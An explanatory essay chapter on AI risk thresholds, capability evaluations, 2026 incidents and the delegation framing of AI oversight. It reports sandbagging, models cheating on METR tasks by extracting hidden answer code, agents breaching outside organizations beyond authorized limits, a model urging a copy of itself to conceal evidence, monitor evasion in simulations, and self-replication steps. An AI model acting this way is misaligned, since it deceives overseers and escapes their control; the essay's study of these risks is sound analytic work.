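Karnofsky's last criterion is that a tripwire should help people design a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run. For the first tripwire, the AI might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. This would be slow and expensive, but evaluators wouldn't have to run it often, because they could use easier tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that failed those would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, though passing them would be little evidence that it has the dangerous ability. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder test is left to provide reassurance, so Karnofsky thinks people should assume a strong possibility that the model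 has the dangerous ability.

Karnofsky's damage levels are much lower than the other thresholds in the debate about existential risk. Ten billion dollars, for example, is 1 percent of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The tripwires would therefore trigger safeguards for many systems that couldn't endanger humanity. For existential risk this is mostly an advantage, because developers would have to build strong safeguards before humanity's survival depended on them.

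### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its current version on 8 July, contains four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain its existing filters, access controls, security and searches for ways around them |
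| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
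| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields such as AI, energy or weapons | Log all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports that outsiders review |

None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks. OpenAI has thresholds for these, and in September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. The three companies' policies have therefore never been directly comparable. Even when they cover the same danger, they can differ in how much help from a model they count as too much. In 2024, Google DeepMind's first biological threshold concerned a model that significantly helped nonexperts develop known threats, while OpenAI's threshold at the time also covered a model that enabled an expert to develop a new one. Karnofsky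 quotes both and points out that such wording leaves test designers a lot of room for interpretation.

The required response to crossing a threshold has changed more than the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

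Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are taking similar care. It justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force, since a threshold that stops only the most careful company may not make the world safer. But every leading company could make the same argument, and if each continues because the others would, companies that reach a threshold will write reports without stopping.

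Stelling and colleagues found similar problems across the industry before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development, so nobody could predict from the documents what the companies would do. A company that combined its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. These scores measure written commitments, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

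### A threshold reached by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been hard to apply. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to determine with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

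"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which multiplies their effective resources by 9. At double the rate, those resources would be multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The overall pace of progress had only about doubled.

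Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to see the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't.

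METR also studied later models, including unreleased ones. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This range includes 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the rate had doubled. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with progress before AI contributed significantly, so if AI was already contributing significantly before October 2025, METR's ratio understates the acceleration as the policy defines it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

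On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns a trend and the earlier statement concerns a single model. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. That figure is below the required doubling, but it is a lower bound, so the actual speedup could have been twofold or more.

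Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold makes sense because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after developers have done the research that caused it. Anthropic admits that it has previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. But a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a real concern in a race, but withholding the evidence means the public has to take the most important threshold decision so far largely on trust.

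Crossing the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. The company had already finished one of the measures it planned for this stage, an internal search for ways around its safeguards that would outperform the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October and removed it from the list on 19 October. The company also said it didn't expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of that work.

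### Which thresholds would detect prepotence

Some of these thresholds would give a useful warning of prepotence, but none would detect it directly, because none requires anyone to find out whether a united humanity could stop the system.

Automated research comes closest, since it resembles the technological autonomy that Critch and Krueger describe. But it is a lower threshold, because a system only has to replace the researchers at one company, not outperform all the researchers in the world. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than research in other fields and partly because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. AI research is a good place for an early warning, provided the warning leaves enough time to act.

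The threshold for misaligned systems covers a different route, in which a fairly weak system might sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The first system wouldn't be prepotent, and people could switch it off, but the next one might already be compromised. Capability tests designed only to detect great power would miss this. Safeguards against it are also less developed. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically described open research questions instead of plans for handling loss of control.

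The thresholds for weapons mostly concern smaller catastrophes. An attack on the scale of COVID-19 would be terrible, but humanity survived COVID-19, and a model that helped somebody carry out such an attack would not itself have transformed the Earth. A cyber threshold is closer to existential concern, because breaking into well-defended computers could help a system escape from its developers or take over other people's machines. This is one of several abilities that a takeover might require. GPT-6 Astra's designation is therefore a reason to pay more attention to the other abilities, but it isn't evidence that people couldn't stop the model.

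Anthropic's four thresholds don't include persuasion, so a system could acquire the social acumen that Critch and Krueger worry about without crossing any of them. Karnofsky's third tripwire would cover part of this ability, although changing votes cheaply is much easier than getting nations to give up their resources. His list omits fast physical replication because he assumes that AI systems act through computers, as a remote worker would.

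A larger gap is that each company mainly tests its own models, so its tests would miss the dangers of uncoordinated development. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and their thresholds can cover only the dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Why tests can understate ability

All of these policies depend on tests, and a model may fail a test because the tester did not get the best out of it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that this had hidden much, but such techniques can have a large effect. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds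 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Someone who can recognize a correct answer will therefore get much more from that model than its single-attempt score suggests.

A model's abilities can also grow after testing, because users may connect it to better tools or train it further. A thief who has copied the model can do both without the developer's restrictions. An early version of Anthropic's policy tried to allow for this with a safety buffer. Its evaluations were supposed to give warning before developers had scaled up a model sixfold. In one domain, the company admitted that it hadn't designed the tests to establish this buffer and couldn't confidently predict one with its methods.

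A model that can tell when it is being tested might do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The better it is at this, the less reliable a low score is. Anthropic expects that once AI research is automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. It recommends that developers at that stage consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

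Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A model might guide a volunteer through a laboratory exercise with clean equipment and good supplies, but be much less useful to a real criminal who has neither. Understating a model's ability is the more serious error, because it could leave an existential danger without safeguards, while overstating it leads to unnecessary safeguards and delays. This is a good reason to set thresholds well below the level at which a system would become dangerous.

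### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part and 116 finished.

The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed one. They wanted different types of threshold for different decisions, such as whether to examine a system more closely and whether to release it. Most thought that a company should tell the public when a system exceeds a threshold. They also expected conflicts of interest, because companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit.

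The experts disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many there should be. They agreed most on openness. Beyond telling people that a system has crossed a threshold, they reached no consensus on what a company should do next, which is the most important decision. Anthropic's announcement in November partly meets their standard. It disclosed the crossing, but outsiders can't verify much of the reasoning.

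Schuett and colleagues did not ask survey participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and they note that their questions may have suggested that thresholds were. Some participants raised doubts anyway. The answers also predate every threshold crossing described above, so the same people might now be more specific about what should happen after a threshold is crossed.

### Compute thresholds and published limits

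Lawmakers need a criterion they can apply before anyone has tested a model. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is convenient because developers can measure it easily and predict it before training begins. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give European officials a safety framework.

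California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. As Stelling and colleagues note, it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and a company whose framework makes fewer commitments has fewer that it can be fined for breaking.

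Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer can match this year's 10²⁵-operation model next year with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the year after with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations would miss both later models. It would also include large models that can't do anything dangerous. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination. The experts in the survey were divided about how useful these thresholds are, but widely agreed that nobody should use them alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

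Critch and Krueger had proposed research on a broader version of this idea in 2020: *capacity oversight criteria*, which would specify when an AI technology has so much capacity that its developers need outside oversight. They also warned that such criteria could backfire, because a company or country could stop just short of a published limit and get as much power as possible without any of the consequences. A developer facing the European limit, for example, could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

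Keeping the limit secret would prevent developers from stopping just short of it, but honest developers couldn't plan for a rule they didn't know and would have little reason to trust it. Regulators can instead combine compute limits with capability tests, because stopping just short of several limits at once is harder. They can also set the limit far enough below the point at which people would lose control that a system just under the limit is still safe. A developer who stops there has then done what the regulators wanted.

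## How close present systems come

Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems deployed in 2020 posed no existential risk. Those systems had limited abilities and uses, and current systems can do more and are used for more. AI agents now run experiments and write software inside the companies that build them, and in 2026 several agents broke into the computers of outside organizations. The conclusion may still be right for current systems, but it needs new evidence.

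### What a time horizon measures

For technological autonomy, people most often cite METR's *time horizons*. METR hires specialists to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human specialists, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

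METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here p(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, a value invented for this example. The model then has an 80 percent chance of completing a four-hour task, but a 99 percent chance only if the task takes about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for a system that can check its work and try again, but a system that has to hide from its operators might get only one attempt.

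A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for two days. METR's specialists have about five years of experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing the project, so they take longer than somebody who works on it every day. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

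The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked, but it does not apply to the recent growth, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

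### Why the horizons have become unreliable

METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, the curve has to extend past the longest ones, so small changes in the data greatly affect the estimate.

Models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts that involved cheating.

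| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

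In November, METR released a new set of measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), from the news site Newsroom America, summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of the tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

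In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the longer horizons are misleading even where METR measures them correctly. He says data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally imply far shorter horizons on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

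Naam's objection is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in an office or laboratory. But usage data may understate ability, because employees might give models only the tasks they already trust them with. Naam also has hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

Scientists have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach isn't working. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of work with what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers submitted to a leading conference and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the researchers who wrote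 the papers could judge its work in detail because they had spent months on the same problem.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits and full internet access. Both agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

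The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but abandoned them after small and badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they correctly judged that their papers weren't good enough. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again.

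To check whether the software connecting the model to its tools had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. The model failed in nearly all the same ways. The evidence still comes from only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also did not get stuck in engineering errors they couldn't resolve, although nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction about this thought they would.

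What these failures mean for technological autonomy depends on how much of the progress in AI requires this kind of research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies can make most of their progress by improving scores on well-defined tests, agents with poor judgment could still do most of the work of AI development.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its models lead. In September 2026, it reported that the share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the research that models lead. The index relies partly on Anthropic's own models to rate how much models contributed.

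METR's eleven-week investigation is better evidence because outsiders did it. Its estimate of a twofold acceleration applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

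Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Tests may have understated what Anthropic's older models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also warned that the baseline might be unusually low, and that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check. These doubts all concern the size of the acceleration, which is hard to explain away completely.

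Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees had answered quickly in informal polls. Even if the estimate were accurate, research overall might speed up only modestly. If researchers spent half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, making the first half 12 times as fast would cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 percent of the original. Research would then go about 1.8 times as fast.

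In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said METR had found that AI had so far been unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that METR also thought development could, by default, accelerate further.

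Technological autonomy, which requires outperforming the world's best experts combined, is a much higher threshold than any of this. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns software and AI research, and it gives little indication of whether an AI system could develop new materials, run a mine or build a factory. Present systems are clearly below the threshold, though they already help to build the systems that might reach it.

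### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI sooner. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose the next step of progress takes 10 months and each step makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each step requires 1.2 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.2/1.5, or 80 percent, as long. The steps then take 10 months, 8 months, 6.4 months and so on. Taken literally, infinitely many steps would fit into 50 months, so something left out of the calculation, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to slow progress down. If each step instead requires 1.8 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.2 times as long. The steps then take 10, 12 and 14.4 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research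 just as much as in the first case.

METR's estimate that progress has doubled doesn't distinguish between these two cases because it doesn't measure how much harder the next improvements will be. METR saw no evidence of important bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. thezvi writes that an extrapolation would put full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its successors without human help, less than a year away, but calls this extrapolation naive. However, the same post notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so careful forecasters have recently underestimated the speedup.

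Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and METR says that even researchers who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the question from published data.

### Replication

Critch and Krueger had in mind a system that could use up the Earth's physical resources before anyone could intervene, which is much harder than a program copying itself to another computer. If a language model and each of its copies made one new copy a day, there would be about a million after 20 days, but only if they could find a million sets of suitable machines. They would also depend on chips made by people, who could stop making more. Digital copying matters mainly because a system with copies in many places is harder to switch off.

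*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models can carry out the separate steps of replicating on their own. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's computers, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably, and the institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

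With ten attempts, a model needs only about a 7 percent chance of success per attempt to be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Nine failures have no consequences in a test, but a single failure outside one might alert somebody. The tasks also measure the components separately, whereas a model would have to complete all of them in order.

Later that year, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models succeeded on about 60 percent of its replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model now. The safest reading is that the component tasks are no longer much of an obstacle in the laboratory, but nobody has published good evidence on whether a current model could combine them against real defenses.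 The unauthorized access incidents of 2026 suggest that some defenses are weaker than people assumed.

Physical replication looks much further off. AI systems don't run factories that build more factories, and none of these tests is designed to measure whether they could. Language models could still bring physical replication closer by helping with the engineering, in which case it would result from technological autonomy.

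### From persuading individuals to moving nations

AI systems come closest to exceeding human experts in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially useful evidence because giving money costs people something, whereas they can say they have changed their minds without meaning it.

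An AI system nearly three times as effective as a human canvasser could still fail to persuade most people. If a canvasser persuaded 5 people in 100 to donate and an AI system persuaded 15, the other 85 would still say no. Donating is also a small decision that one person can make alone, often for a cause they already think is good. Handing a nation's mines, factories or army to an AI system would harm many powerful people, who would hear about it and try to prevent it, possibly with persuasive AI systems of their own. Even a fully persuaded president would need officials to carry out the order, and a successor might reverse it.

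An AI system could close some of this gap without becoming much more persuasive. It can talk to millions of people at once, and small effects are enough to change the outcome when opinion is closely divided. If a candidate is losing an election by 2 percentage points, changing the minds of slightly more than 1 percent of voters reverses the result. A system might also spend months building relationships with a few unusually powerful people, which an experiment with strangers would not measure.

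Winning an election takes much less than social acumen in Critch and Krueger's sense. Critch's imagined AI politician also brokers deals between countries and breaks up coalitions against it. This requires judgment about what people will do over years, and METR found models to be weakest at judgment. A model can be very convincing without being a good strategist, which is a danger of its own because people may trust its advice more than they should.

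No one has tested anything close to the full ability, and it is hard to think of an ethical way to do so. The most relevant near-term test is probably whether a model can persuade the few people who oversee it to relax a safeguard or ignore a warning. Nations might also cede control without being manipulated, because using AI is cheaper. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it. Tests of persuasion are informative only about the active kind.

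### What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Whether people could stop a system depends partly on whether it stays within its limits. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models and an unreleased internal model had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The company disclosed another incident in September. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same months.

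Whether these incidents count as losses of control depends on the definition. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Code of Practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The agents went where nobody had authorized them to go, so their developers were not reliably directing them. The International AI Safety Report adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". The incidents don't meet that condition, because the companies regained control.

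Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict such failures before they become serious. They score how far a model's objectives diverge from what people want, how capable it is of causing harm and how well it evades monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so one low score keeps the total low. On a scale from 0 to 1, for instance, a model that scores 0.9 on the first two and 0.1 on evasion gets about 0.08.

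They compared these scores with what 13 models did in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. For individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score explains only about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it was better at evading monitoring.

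This supports examining tendencies as well as abilities, but it is weaker evidence about real loss of control. The simulated cases combine the same traits that the scores measure, so some correlation is expected. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model that read the records only after each case had finished and so could not intervene. A better monitor might have caught many of the failures.

### What a successful pause demonstrates

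Developers paused or cancelled several projects in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. After an agent reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

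These pauses are good evidence that people can still stop training a leading model when its developer wants to. Training requires many chips in known buildings, and the developer's staff can halt it. The pauses also show that competition does not make stopping impossible, because companies with strong commercial reasons to continue stopped, at least for a while.

These pauses are weaker evidence that developers could stop a system that resists. A pause works as easily on a powerful model that cooperates as on a weak one, so it doesn't show which kind the developer has. The companies also had to know that something was wrong, and an agent that concealed its activity might have continued. Wiener had the same concern, that operators would find out too late.

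Pausing training doesn't remove the models that people already use. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose files other people have downloaded. Stopping every copy would require those people's cooperation or control over their machines.

Critch and Krueger's definition, however, assumes that everyone agrees to stop the system. In that case, people could almost certainly stop present AI systems, which depend on data centers, power stations and chip factories that need human workers. Losing the systems would be expensive but survivable. They have also changed the Earth much less than humanity has. No present system is therefore prepotent, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the uncertain measurements of what the models can do.

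Actual agreement is much harder to get. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. METR, which was investigating Anthropic at the time, found that the company's progress was accelerating. The companies could slow down, but each would like the others to do so too, and some people whose cooperation they need don't want a slowdown.

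Better behavior in tests can also be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorized limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The company's own test therefore shows a large improvement, but the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it may not carry over to the next model.

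When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it meant OpenAI could detect such behavior and was willing to report it. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In one reported incident, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

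METR thinks that evaluators can't distinguish good behavior from successful concealment by testing a finished model before release, and that they would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. This could help establish whether a model is behaving well or concealing bad behavior, provided the evaluators can also tell the public what they find.

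## Delegation from people to AI systems

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They wanted terms that would also fit cases where thousands of copies of a model work for different people. A developer can be satisfied that its model behaves well and still have little idea what those copies will do.

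The usual term, *alignment*, works well for one person and one system. But suppose two neighbors each have an AI lawyer that does exactly what its owner wants, and the lawyers spend years suing each other. Each lawyer is aligned with its owner, but it's unclear whether the pair is aligned, or what that would mean. Critch thinks people can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling these questions. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* adds that individually aligned systems could still cause extinction together, much as drivers who only want to get to work pollute the air.

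Talking about delegation also keeps responsibility with people. A city that delegates its street lighting to a simple timer is still to blame if the lights go out. Critch and Krueger avoided the word "assistance" because it describes the relationship from the system's side, and they didn't want their arguments to depend on AI systems having a perspective. The drawback of "delegation" is that it suggests somebody decided to hand over a task, when AI systems can also take on tasks that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

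### The four cases

Critch and Krueger distinguish four cases by the number of principals and the number of AI systems, listing the principals first. A power grid can illustrate all four.

| Case | Example | What becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One utility uses one AI system to match supply to demand | Getting the system to do what the utility wants |
| Single/multi | The same utility uses separate systems for its power stations, batteries and repair crews | Getting the systems to work together |
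| Multi/single | Several cities share one system | Agreeing on whose power it should cut in a shortage |
| Multi/multi | Several utilities run their own systems, which trade power with each other | Preventing harm that no utility intended or can fix alone |

The first case is essentially the alignment problem. A utility with 5,000 employees counts as one principal if it is organized well enough for a system to treat it as a single person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an organization meets this condition. If the engineers want to spend money on maintenance and the owners want to save it, the system may in effect have two principals, even though only one company signed the contract.

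### Comprehension, instruction and control

Delegating well to an AI system takes three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how the system works and what it will do, *instruction* is telling it what to do, and *control* is keeping or regaining command when the first two fail. Critch explained them to the Future of Life Institute with the example of Alice delegating a task to Bob. In comprehension, information passes from Bob to Alice, and in instruction, it passes from Alice to Bob. Control lets Alice take the task back if the communication has gone wrong.

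Suppose an electric utility tells its AI system to keep costs as low as possible, and the system puts off repairs until a storm brings down the lines. The instruction was bad because it left out reliability. The utility might have noticed the plan months earlier with better comprehension of the system. Control would at least let its engineers take over during the storm and run the grid themselves.

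Even if unplugging a machine counts as an instruction, carried out by the laws of physics, Critch and Krueger argue that it is a very special kind, because its purpose is to override all the others. Unplugging works even if the system has misunderstood all its earlier instructions, whereas a typed command to stop works only if the system reads it, interprets it correctly and obeys. By this standard, a stop button that only sends a message to the software is an instruction like the typed command.

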